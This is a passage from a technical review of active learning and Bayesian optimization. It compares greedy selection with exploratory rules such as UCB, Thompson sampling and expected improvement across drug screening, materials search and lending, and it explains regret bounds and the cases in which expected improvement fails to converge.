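*Explainable Active Learning Framework for Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction* (2025) compares selection protocols on four more drug targets. Every protocol started with 60 random compounds and added 30 in each of ten rounds. One used greedy selection for seven rounds and then picked the most uncertain compounds for three, while another picked the most uncertain compounds for seven rounds and then used greedy selection for three. On a score for how early they found the top 2% of compounds, the mostly greedy protocol was ahead on all four targets, but by no more than 0.02. On the coronavirus main protease, it scored 0.40 and the mostly uncertainty-based protocol scored 0.38.

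The choice of surrogate mattered far more. On the same protease, changing the Gaussian process's kernel (its measure of similarity) raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.55. A rule that added one standard deviation to every prediction scored 0.18, less than half the score of the protocols that alternated between purely greedy and purely exploratory selection. Exploration can therefore make results worse if the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. No protocol was greedy throughout, so the study can't show how much would be lost by never exploring.

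### A search that ran out of new materials

The clearest recent case of a greedy loop getting stuck comes from materials science. *Material exploration through active learning* (Brorsson, Klein Moberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for oxides that release and take up oxygen, which are useful in cleaner fuel processing. The search used a fast simulation instead of laboratory experiments. The paper compares greedy selection with *Thompson sampling*, which draws one plausible value at random for each candidate and measures the candidates with the highest draws.

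In one task, the oxide had to help produce carbon monoxide and hydrogen. With a Gaussian process as the surrogate, greedy selection found many good materials quickly, but after 12 rounds it proposed only duplicates, much as the loop with five designs kept measuring C. Thompson sampling continued to find new materials, with a higher average score than any other combination. Pure exploration found poor materials on average, but its best material in each round was nearly as good as the other rules' best. Brorsson and colleagues conclude that promising materials remained in areas that greedy selection had not visited.

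In the other task, separating oxygen from air, greedy selection did slightly better, but neither rule found any material much better than those in the starting data. If the starting data already contain designs about as good as any the search can reach, exploration has little left to find, and comparing the rules can't show what greedy selection would lose elsewhere.

### Earlier benchmarks

The best-known result in favor of greedy selection is older and much larger. In *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*, Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2021) used libraries of molecules that had already been scored by docking, a computer calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein. In a library of about 100 million, they looked for the 50,000 molecules with the best scores. Each campaign began with a random batch, and an acquisition rule then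 chose five more batches of the same size. The surrogate was a neural network that takes each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds.

| Share of the library tested | Top molecules found by greedy selection | Top molecules found by an optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| 1.2% | 66.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6% | 47.1% | 48.7% |

At the largest budget, greedy selection missed about 5,350 of the 50,000 molecules, about twice as many as the 2,600 or so that the optimistic rule missed. Greedy selection still found about 89% of them and the optimistic rule about 95%, both far more than the 2.4% expected from random testing.

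On smaller libraries the order reversed. With 10,560 molecules and a simpler neural network, greedy selection found 66.8% of the top 100 after testing 6% of the library, more than any of the four exploring rules. To test whether library size was the reason, Graff and colleagues compared the rules on random subsets of two million molecules from the large library. The rules ranked much as they had on the full library. The advantage of optimism therefore seems to depend more on the property being optimized than on the number of candidates.

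Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization*, varied the number of dimensions instead. They ran greedy selection and expected improvement on 24 standard mathematical test functions, with 300 measurements per run, the first ten chosen without the surrogate. In two dimensions, greedy selection was ahead for roughly the first 60 measurements but often stalled later. By the end, expected improvement was significantly better on 8 functions and greedy selection on 3, all of which have a single peak. In five or more dimensions, greedy selection was better on most functions.

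In *Greed is Good*, De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2021) tested a rule that usually picks a design with the best prediction and occasionally picks one at random. They used ten problems with 1 to 10 variables. The rule did at least as well as expected improvement and the optimistic rule on problems with few variables, and better on those with more.

These two studies suggest that exploration matters less as the number of variables grows. In the newer results of Feng and colleagues, however, expected improvement outperformed greedy selection on problems with 14 to 22 variables. The number of variables is only one influence, and the starting data and the surrogate also differed greatly between the studies.

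### Why greedy selection often does well

Greedy selection loses less when its starting data are broad. In a library of 2.1 million molecules, Graff and colleagues trained the surrogate once, on 8,400 random molecules, then tested its top 42,000 in a single batch and found 92.7% of the best 1,000. Spreading the same number of tests over five rounds, with retraining in between, raised that to 97.6%. Most of the success therefore came from the random sample, which provided exploration before the loop had chosen any of its own training data.

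Large batches make underestimates less dangerous. In the library of 100 million, the largest batches held about 400,000 molecules, eight times as many as the 50,000 the campaign was looking for. A top molecule did not need to be near the head of the ranking. It only had to be among the first 400,000 untested molecules in one of the five rounds. A laboratory that measures one design per round leaves no such margin, because a good design in second place gets no label that round. (Large batches also have a cost, since the loop learns nothing between tests in the same batch.)

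Some surrogates also generalize well enough to leave few serious underestimates. After training on a random 1% of the 2.1 million molecules, the neural network's ranking of the whole library had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ranking. Good generalization can't fully explain the result on the library of 10,560, where greedy selection was also the best rule even though the correlation after training on 1% was only 0.45. Graff and colleagues point out that surrogates often estimate their own uncertainty badly, which hurts every rule that relies on those estimates but not greedy selection.

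Finally, a surrogate's errors can cause accidental exploration. Rehbach and colleagues, following an earlier argument by De Ath and colleagues, suggest that this is why greedy selection did well in many dimensions. A surrogate with little data there is so inaccurate that its predicted best design may be far from the real one, and the greedy rule samples widely as one error after another misdirects it. Brorsson and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, and greedy selection sampled a larger area and kept adding new materials in every round.

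This may also explain why greedy selection did worse in Feng and colleagues' full search. Their surrogate started with 1,000 measured designs instead of ten, and greedy selection kept testing designs that were close together. A better surrogate makes fewer of the large errors that would move the search elsewhere.

Accidental exploration is an unreliable substitute for deliberate exploration, because it leads the loop to regions that the surrogate overrates and reaches regions that the surrogate underrates only by luck.

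### Could these benchmarks detect a blind spot?

Researchers study the losses from greedy selection in pools where every design already has a value, because a campaign has no record of the best designs it missed. These replays are easier than many real searches because they can test a larger share of the candidates. In the Sanofi replay, each rule eventually selected 58% of the pool, whereas the two laboratory campaigns mentioned at the start measured less than 2% of their candidates. With that much of the Sanofi pool tested, even a compound that the surrogate badly underrates has a good chance of being selected, and random selection finds more than half of the best compounds.

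The pool was also the product of exploration. It held only compounds that chemists had thought worth making, and new chemical families entered it when the chemists moved on to them. A greedy rule in the replay could fail to select a new family, but the chemists had already come up with it. If they had followed the same greedy rule during the project, some of those families might not have been in the data.

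The loss is also harder to see on smooth problems. When Graff and colleagues repeated greedy campaigns on the 2.1 million molecules from different random starts, the campaigns converged on largely the same molecules. They attribute this to a fairly smooth relation between a molecule's structure and its docking score. With such a relation, a good molecule tends to have good neighbors, so a search can reach it by small steps from many directions. Gramacy's greedy runs, by contrast, did not all end in the same place. A blind spot would do the most damage when good molecules are surrounded by poor ones. Graff and colleagues say more research is needed on whether such molecules are harder to find.

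The usual score, the percentage of hits found, also doesn't show whether a selection rule missed a whole chemical family. Suppose 45 of 50 hits come from one family and 5 from another. A rule that never tests the second family can still score 90%, the same as a rule that misses five hits scattered across both. Missing the family is worse for a drug project, because a second family offers an alternative if the first turns out to be toxic. The 5,350 molecules that greedy selection missed in the docking library could be scattered or could include whole families, and the percentage would be the same. Of the studies that count hits, the Sanofi replay is the most informative on this point, because its maps show the families as well as the total.

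Regret avoids this problem but requires a known optimum. Feng and colleagues took theirs from a sample of 50,000 random designs and a guided search with up to 100,000 more evaluations. The formula for random audits gives the random sample alone a 95% chance of hitting any region that holds at least 0.006% of the designs. The guided search could find narrower peaks, but only if something led it to them. If both missed the true best design, every rule's reported regret is too low.

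Comparing two rules also reveals only the losses that one of them avoids. For example, the 19 stuck runs of Zhang and colleagues used a version of expected improvement, and a greedy rule that stopped in the same region would have tied with it. A small gap between greedy selection and an exploring rule can therefore mean that greedy selection loses little, or that both rules fail in the same way.

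*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) lists early exploitation around a suboptimal region among the practical difficulties of automated materials research. Measuring how much laboratories lose to it would require benchmarks with several separate families of good designs, starting data that leave out some of those families, and budgets far smaller than the pool. Researchers would also need to report how often each selection rule misses a family completely, because an average over many campaigns can look good even when a few never find the best family.

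## How does optimism under uncertainty correct underestimates?

The five-design loop settled on C because greedy selection ranked D by its predicted value of 4, regardless of how uncertain that prediction was. Optimism instead ranks each design by an *upper value*, which is chosen so that the true value very probably lies below it. The upper value is usually the predicted value plus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation.

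Suppose every prediction in the example has a standard deviation of 4 before any measurement, and the upper value is two standard deviations above the prediction. D then has an upper value of 12. Measurements still have no noise, so once the laboratory measures a design, its upper value equals its true value.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Optimism measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | |
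| Upper value before round 1 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 13 | A, which returns 5 |
| Before round 2 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 13 | B, which returns 6 |
| Before round 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 12 | 13 | C, which returns 7 |
| Before round 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | E, which returns 3 |
| Before round 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 3 | D, which returns 10 |
| Before round 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | D again, which returns 10 |

The first three rounds are the same as under greedy selection. In round 4, C's upper value is only 7, so the loop moves on to E and then to D. The drawback is that one round goes to E, the worst of the five designs.

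### Why the remaining errors get corrected

Let $U_t(x)$ be the upper value of design $x$ in round $t$, and suppose that no design's true value exceeds its upper value. The loop measures the design $x_t$ with the highest upper value, so

$$f(x^*) \;\le\; U_t(x^*) \;\le\; U_t(x_t), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t) \;\le\; U_t(x_t) - f(x_t).$$

The regret of a round is at most the measured design's upper value minus its true value. Measuring the design reduces this overestimate, so each test either finds a good design or lowers an upper value that was too high. Greedy selection has no such guarantee because a design's true value can exceed its predicted value, as it did for D, which had a predicted value of 4 and a true value of 10.

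The earlier condition for a lasting false low leads to the same conclusion. With upper values in place of predictions, D would stay unmeasured only if its upper value were below the true value of some other design. That can't happen to the best design if its upper value is at least its true value. D would be tested even if its upper value were below its true value, as long as it was above 7. The loop would leave D unmeasured only if D's standard deviation were below 1.5.

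High upper values are not enough by themselves, because the overestimates must also shrink as data come in. If every design had an upper value of a million, no design would be underestimated, but the loop would have to try all of them. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the same point about optimistic models in general.

### Upper bounds for separate options

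When a test of one option reveals nothing about the others, as with the two catalysts, the uncertainty about each option depends on how often the laboratory has tested it. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) gave an early rule for this case. The laboratory first finds the leader, which is the option with the highest average among those that have had at least a set share of the tests. It then takes the options in turn and tests each one, unless the option's upper bound has fallen below the leader's average, in which case it tests the leader instead.

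Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a simpler rule called UCB1, for results between 0 and 1. After testing each option once, it always picks the option $j$ with the highest value of

$$\bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the option's average result, $n_j$ the number of times the laboratory has tested it, and $n$ the number of tests of all options together. The second term shrinks when the laboratory tests the option and slowly grows when it tests others. An option with a poor early record therefore always gets another chance eventually.

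The unlucky start made greedy selection abandon the better catalyst permanently. After the same start, UCB1 tries that catalyst again by round 7, even if the worse one succeeds every time until then.

Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's expected regret after $n$ tests is at most

$$8\sum_{i}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \Bigl(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Bigr)\sum_i \Delta_i,$$

where the sums run over the inferior options and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one. The proof starts from the observation that UCB1 picks an inferior option only for one of three reasons:

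1. The best option's average is so unluckily low that even its upper bound is below its true value.
2. The inferior option's average is too high by more than its own second term.
3. The laboratory has tested the inferior option so rarely that its second term is more than half the gap.

The third reason no longer applies once the option has been tested $8\ln n/\Delta_i^2$ times. The first two become so rare as testing continues that they add only a constant to the expected number of tests.

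For the catalysts, with a gap of 0.4, the bound on UCB1's average loss is about 140 successes over 1,000 rounds. Greedy selection loses only a little over 20 on average, so the bound alone is no reason to prefer UCB1 in a campaign of that length. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound rises only to about 232, while greedy selection's average loss exceeds 2,000.

No rule can do much better than logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins consider rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$, whatever the true values are. They prove that in the long run, any such rule must test each inferior option at least about $\ln n / I$ times. Here $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily results can distinguish the inferior option from one as good as the best. For options with success rates $p$ and $q$, where $q$ is the best,

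$$I = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For the two catalysts, $I$ is 0.51, which gives about 14 tests of the worse catalyst in 1,000 rounds and 27 in a million. The UCB1 guarantee allows about 345 in 1,000 rounds. Maillard, Munos and Stoltz, among others, later analyzed rules that use this divergence directly and match Lai and Robbins's limit in long campaigns.

Random tests can achieve logarithmic regret too, but only if they become rarer at the right rate. Auer and colleagues note that testing at random with a constant probability makes regret linear, because the tests continue at the same rate indefinitely. In their simulations, a rule that made random tests with probability proportional to $1/n$ usually did best when they tuned it to the problem, but it deteriorated quickly when they tuned it badly. It also did worse when there were many inferior options of different quality,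 because it tested the worst options at random as often as the promising ones. A variant of UCB1 came close to the tuned rule in most cases without tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

### Upper bounds for a Gaussian process

A campaign with sixty million recipes cannot test each one even once, so a measurement has to lower the upper values of many designs. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, studied a rule that does this with a Gaussian process. If $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ are the predicted value and spread after $t-1$ measurements, the rule measures

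$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ sets how many standard deviations the upper value lies above the prediction.

This rule also works when similar designs give disappointing results. If D is two length scales from A, A's low result reduces D's prediction by about half a point but barely narrows its spread, so D's upper value falls only from 12 to 11.4.

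The main theorem of Srinivas and colleagues assumes a finite set $S$ of designs, normal noise with a known variance $\eta^2$, and a true function drawn at random from the same Gaussian process that serves as the surrogate. It also assumes that no design's initial spread exceeds 1. If

$$\beta_t = 2\ln\frac{|S|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret satisfies

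$$R_T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{8\,T\beta_T\gamma_T}{\ln(1+\eta^{-2})}}\qquad\text{for every } T.$$

Here $\gamma_T$ is the greatest amount of information about the function that any $T$ measurements could provide. The proof has four steps.

1. A normal variable rarely falls many standard deviations from its mean. The chosen $\beta_t$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every true value stays within $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ spreads of its prediction, for all designs and all rounds together.
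2. When this holds, the argument above limits the regret of a round to the distance between the upper value and the truth at $x_t$. Since the truth is also at most $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ spreads below the prediction, $r_t \le 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$.
3. Measuring a design with a large spread yields a lot of information. In total, the measurements yield $\tfrac12\sum_t \ln\bigl(1+\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\eta^2\bigr)$, which cannot exceed $\gamma_T$. The loop therefore can't keep finding designs with large spreads.
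4. The third step limits the sum of the squared regrets, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $R_T^2 \le T\sum_t r_t^2$, turns this into a limit on the total.

The result is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, which depends on how much one measurement reveals about other designs. With the most common kernel and $d$ variables, $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\ln T)^{d+1}$, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

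With ten ingredients, $(\ln T)^{11}$ is already over a billion at 1,000 rounds, so the bound is useful only for much longer campaigns. The multiplier is also conservative. For sixty million recipes and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem sets it at 6.5 standard deviations in the first round and 7.8 by round 100. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing $\beta_t$ by 5, which cuts the multiplier by more than half.

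They also prove a version for a fixed function that need not come from the Gaussian process, if the researchers know a limit on how rough it is. That version needs a multiplier of several hundred by round 100, far more than anyone would use in practice. For a related method with noise-free measurements, de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) prove in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* that regret falls almost exponentially with the number of measurements $t$, compared with roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$ under noise.

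### Thompson sampling and expected improvement

Two other popular rules use the surrogate's spread without calculating an upper bound. In *Thompson sampling*, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes it, the optimizer each round draws one version of the problem at random from those that remain plausible given the data, then takes the action that would be best if that version were true. With a Gaussian process, the draw is a whole function, so the sampled values of similar designs rise and fall together. The chance of measuring a design equals the surrogate's probability that it is the best.

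*Expected improvement* explores by weighing possible gains. It ranks each design by the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, $y_{\text{best}}$, counting a worse result as zero. For a normal prediction with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, this is

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - y_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\text{best}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty. A design predicted to be worse than the current best can still score well if its spread is wide.

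In the five-design example, after the loop has measured A, B and C, the rules compare the other designs with C as follows.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper value | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Expected improvement | 0 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling measures it | 53% | 19% | 28% |

Expected improvement measures E and then D, as the optimistic rule does. Thompson sampling will probably repeat C first, but it could choose D in any round. Once the loop has measured E, the chance of choosing D rises to 23% per round, so ten more rounds would miss D only about 8% of the time.

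Thompson sampling also recovers from noise. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, the better of the two catalysts still has a one in six chance of being tested next after the unlucky first trials. The method dates from 1933, but according to *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018), researchers long ignored it because it lacked guarantees. In 2012, Kaufmann and colleagues proved that its regret is optimal when results are successes or failures. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) applies it to many problems in which the result of one action also gives information about others.

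All these rules depend on the surrogate's spread. If D's standard deviation were 1 instead of 4, its upper value would be 6 and the optimistic rule would never measure it. Thompson sampling would measure it about once in 740 rounds.

### The bank loan problem

A lender faces the same asymmetry, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Pacchiano and colleagues call this the *bank loan problem*. In their version, a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 1 and a rejection earns 0, so the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%.

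Rejection corresponds to C, since its value is known exactly and never changes. Suppose 60% of a group would repay, but the lender's model predicts 40%. The lender rejects the whole group, so it forgoes an average of 0.2 per applicant and never collects the data that would correct the model.

The general term for such data is *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose main example was bail. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses in lending. Some lenders train only on approved applicants, while others use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from approved applicants or reweighting them. Neither response produces new outcomes, so a wrong belief about a rejected group can persist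 under both.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) shows that a lender who only approves applicants above a cutoff can end up with a cutoff that is too high. The proposed remedy is to get new outcomes by approving some applicants below the cutoff, with limits on how far below and how often.

### Pseudo-Label Optimism

Lenders often use neural networks, whose predictions do not come with a reliable measure of uncertainty. NeuralUCB calculates a bonus from a trained network's internal representation of the applicant and adds it to the network's prediction. Pacchiano and colleagues object that this representation is learned from biased data. If a feature made no difference among approved applicants, the network may have learned to ignore it, and then the bonus will not account for it either.

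The *Pseudo-Label Optimism* (PLOT) method builds optimism into training. It tests whether a network would approve an applicant if its training data already recorded that applicant as having repaid. The lender approves everyone in the first batch, then handles each later batch as follows.

1. *Fit.* The lender trains a base network on the real outcomes of all approved applicants.
2. *Select.* Among new applicants the base network would reject, the lender picks each with probability $\epsilon$.
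3. *Pretend.* The lender adds the selected applicants to a copy of the data, labeled as if they had repaid.
4. *Refit.* The lender trains a copy of the network on this enlarged data set.
5. *Decide.* The lender approves every applicant in the batch whom the copy gives at least a 50% chance of repaying.
6. *Record.* The lender discards the invented labels and adds the real outcomes of approved applicants to the data.

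If the data contain few similar applicants, the copy can easily fit the invented label, and the lender approves the loan. If many similar applicants have defaulted, fitting the label would mean getting many real outcomes wrong, so the copy still predicts a default. The invented label therefore acts like a spread that is wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful.

The stronger the optimistic label, the less likely the lender is to shut out a group that usually repays. In a simplified case, suppose the model judges a group only by its record, and the lender approves its members as long as at least half of the recorded outcomes are repayments. If the true repayment rate is 60%, there is a 2/3 chance that defaults will at some point outnumber repayments and a greedy lender will shut the group out. If the lender counts one invented repayment in each decision, the chance falls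 to 44%, and with ten it falls to about 1%. Any fixed number still leaves some chance of exclusion.

In the theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues, the weight on the invented labels accordingly grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of applicants so far. The theorem assumes that applicants arrive independently from an unchanging population, that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and that everyone's chance differs from 50% by at least some margin the lender knows. Under these conditions, with high probability, the total regret stays below a limit that does not depend on $t$.

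One problem with this result is that the formula for the weight adds up the outcomes of all earlier applicants who resemble the new one, including rejected applicants, whose outcomes the lender never sees. If the formula used only the outcomes the lender sees, the growing weight would eventually overcome any fixed number of defaults, and the lender would have to keep approving a few applicants from bad groups. Total regret would then probably grow roughly as $\sqrt{t}$ instead of leveling off, though the average loss per applicant would still shrink to zero.

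The experiments used simpler settings than the theorem, with a constant weight of 1 and a small $\epsilon$. Pacchiano and colleagues turned three public data sets into loan problems in which the lender should approve people with high incomes, customers who would respond to bank marketing, or images of the digit 5. They measured regret against a network trained on the full data. Each run had 2,000 batches of 32 cases, and they averaged the results over five runs.

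PLOT's regret was competitive with that of greedy selection, random exploration and NeuralUCB on all three data sets, and was the lowest on the digits. Its regret also varied less between runs than that of greedy selection or NeuralUCB. Among the cases the base network would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to approve one that deserved approval as one that did not. Random exploration would have approved both at the same rate.

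### Choosing where to be optimistic

*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, varied how cases were sampled and found a less favorable result for PLOT, which only tied with NeuralUCB on average. Inventing labels for every rejected applicant leads to many bad loans, especially early on, and picking applicants at random with a fixed probability ignores how promising each one is.

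Their method, AdOpt, uses a second classifier to make that choice. A lender knows the features of rejected applicants but not whether they would have repaid, so it can compare their features with those of approved applicants. AdOpt trains the second classifier on a representation of the data in which an adversarial network cannot distinguish approved applicants from new ones. Approved applicants repay more often than the general population because the lender selected them for that. Since the representation hides the difference between the two groups, the second classifier overestimates how likely new applicants are to repay.

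On the income data, 24% of cases were truly positive. The ordinary classifier found 59% of them, and 78% of its approvals were correct. The second classifier found 83%, but it rated 66% of all cases positive, and only 31% of those ratings were correct. It is too optimistic to make decisions by itself, so AdOpt uses it only to select which applicants receive an invented label. Across 25 experiments on each of three data sets, AdOpt had lower average regret than PLOT, NeuralUCB, greedy selection and random exploration.

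More recent work also uses what lenders know about the people they reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses rejected applicants' features to estimate how a model would perform on all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tests a method that penalizes differences between the approved and rejected groups. In its lending simulation, the method approved more high-risk applicants to reduce those differences.

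## What if the model is confident and wrong?

The five-design loop tested D under the optimistic rule only because the surrogate gave D's low prediction a large standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 1 instead of 4, D's upper value would stay below C's 7, and the loop would never test D, the best design.

A surrogate can be confident and wrong because of an ordinary mistake, such as overestimating the length $\ell$ over which similarity fades. In a Gaussian process, the predicted spread at an unmeasured design depends on $\ell$. At distance 1 from the nearest measurement, the spread is 80% of its maximum if $\ell$ is 1, but only 20% if the surrogate wrongly uses an $\ell$ of 5. An optimistic optimizer relies on the spread at unmeasured designs, where researchers cannot compare it with actual errors.

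Expected improvement would still lead the loop to test D in this small example. Without noise, measuring a design again can't improve on the best result, so measured designs score zero. D scores 0.0004, so it ranks first once the loop has measured E. But if designs vary continuously, slight variants of C also keep small positive scores, and the loop tests D only if those scores eventually fall below D's.

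### When expected improvement finds the best design

Vazquez and Bect (2007) proved in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* that they do fall far enough under three conditions. The surrogate's parameters must stay fixed, although researchers may estimate them once from a first batch of data. The true function must be about as smooth as the surrogate's own predictions. The kernel must have the *no-empty-ball property*, which means the spread at a design shrinks to zero only if the loop measures designs arbitrarily close to it.

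To prove this by contradiction, suppose the loop never measures anything within some fixed distance of D. D's spread then stays above some positive level, and so does its expected improvement. But infinitely many measurements in a bounded space must cluster somewhere, and the spread and expected improvement approach zero there. Eventually D has a higher expected improvement than the design the loop is about to measure, which contradicts the rule that the loop measures the design with the highest expected improvement. The measurements therefore come arbitrarily close to every design, including the best.

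This guarantee can take a very long time to matter. In *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, Bull (2011) proved that with fixed parameters and a fairly smooth kernel, the gap between the best design found and the true optimum shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements and $d$ the number of variables. With ten variables, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many measurements.

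### How flat data switch off exploration

Researchers seldom know the right parameters in advance, so most loops re-estimate them from their own data as they go. One of these parameters is the scale $\sigma$, which sets how far values typically vary and multiplies every spread. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\sigma_n^2 = \frac{\hat R_n^2}{n},$$

where $\hat R_n^2$ measures how much variation a function needs to pass through all $n$ results. For designs too far apart to be informative about each other, it is just the sum of squared deviations from the average.

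If the true function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, each result would add about as much variation as the last, and dividing by $n$ would be correct. But Bull shows that for any one function of the smoothness Vazquez and Bect assume, $\hat R_n$ never exceeds a fixed limit $R$. The estimated scale therefore shrinks at least as fast as $R/\sqrt n$, whatever the function does where the loop has not measured.

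Suppose every result is 0 except one, which is −1. Then $\hat R_n^2$ stays just below 1, and the estimated scale is about $1/\sqrt n$. The table compares two unmeasured designs. One has a predicted value of −1 and the widest spread the model allows. The other is a close variant of a measured design, with a predicted value of 0 and a spread of 1% of the scale.

| Measurements | Estimated scale | Expected improvement, uncertain design | Expected improvement, close variant |
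|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.1 | less than $10^{-24}$ | 0.0004 |

With the scale fixed at 1, the uncertain design would keep a score of 0.083. With the estimated scale, it leads after 4 measurements but has no realistic chance of being chosen after 16. Its score falls exponentially with the number of measurements, while the close variant's score falls only in proportion to the scale.

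Bull turns this into a theorem. However small a probability of success one picks, there is a smooth function on which the loop has less than that chance of ever getting within some fixed distance of the best value. The theorem covers kernels that have the no-empty-ball property, so a good kernel does not prevent the failure. (Bull looks for the lowest value, but turning the functions upside down changes nothing.)

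The proof builds a landscape with a flat plain worth 0 and a small basin worth −1.

1. The initial designs very probably all land on the plain, because the basin is small.
2. The loop may test the basin a few times. Each result there is poor, and as the scale shrinks, the plain's scores overtake the basin's for good.
3. A finite number of tests leaves part of the basin unmeasured. Bull puts a narrow peak worth 1 there. Since the loop never measures that spot, the peak changes none of its results and none of its choices.

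The best design in this landscape is surrounded by poor ones, which is where a blind spot seemed likely to do the most damage. According to Vazquez and Bect, Locatelli proved in 1997 that expected improvement converges in one dimension for a surrogate based on Brownian motion, a very rough random path. But Bull cites the same article for the finding that expected improvement may not converge when the loop estimates that surrogate's parameters.

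The length $\ell$ causes similar trouble. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, give the example of a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel assumes that a function changes at a similar rate everywhere, so smooth data from one part of the space count as evidence that the whole function is smooth. Here, the initial assumptions favored short lengths, but the data shifted most of the probability to lengths much longer than the true one. Even averaging over all the plausible lengths left the true function outside the surrogate's range of plausible values.

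### A kernel that is too smooth

Expected improvement can also fail when no kernel parameters are estimated. In Yarotsky's *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2012), the designs are points on a line from −1 to 1, and the surrogate has a fixed Gaussian kernel, the common kernel used in the formulas given earlier. The true function has the same bell shape as the kernel and peaks at 0, where the search starts. The next tests are at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036. The tenth is less than $10^{-43}$ from the peak.

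So far this does no harm, because the loop already has the best design. But if there were a better design in a gap between the tests, the test results would be the same, so the loop would make the same choices and miss it.

The Gaussian kernel assumes functions so smooth that their values at infinitely many points, however close together, determine them everywhere. Tests clustered around one point therefore remove the surrogate's uncertainty about the whole line. Srinivas and colleagues' guarantee for optimistic rules also covers this kernel, but only for functions that fit its assumptions, and the extra peak violates them.

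Yarotsky points out that the examples have only one variable and that real budgets may be too small for the effect to appear. The calculation needed 300-digit arithmetic because ordinary precision ran out after a few steps. Yarotsky still recommends rougher kernels, such as the Matérn family. These have the no-empty-ball property, but Bull's theorem applies to them when the loop estimates its own scale.

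### Keeping the uncertainty from collapsing

Bull's first repair is to stop dividing by $n$ and set $\hat\sigma_n^2 = \hat R_n^2$. In the example above, the scale then stays close to 1. Bull proves that this restores the convergence rates of a fixed scale if the measurements have no noise, the kernel has the right smoothness and the estimated lengths stay within fixed limits. The loop must also keep spreading its tests if every result so far is identical. Nobody can say in advance how long convergence will take, though, because a function can look flat at every tested point and still have a spike between them.

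A second repair relies less on the surrogate. In each round, the loop picks a design uniformly at random with a fixed probability, say 10%, and otherwise uses expected improvement. Bull proves that this converges even with the faulty scale estimate, because random tests eventually reach every region. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\nu/d}$, where $\nu$ is the smoothness of the kernel. With ten variables and $\nu = 2.5$, a common choice, halving the bound takes 16 times as many measurements, instead of 1,024 times as many.

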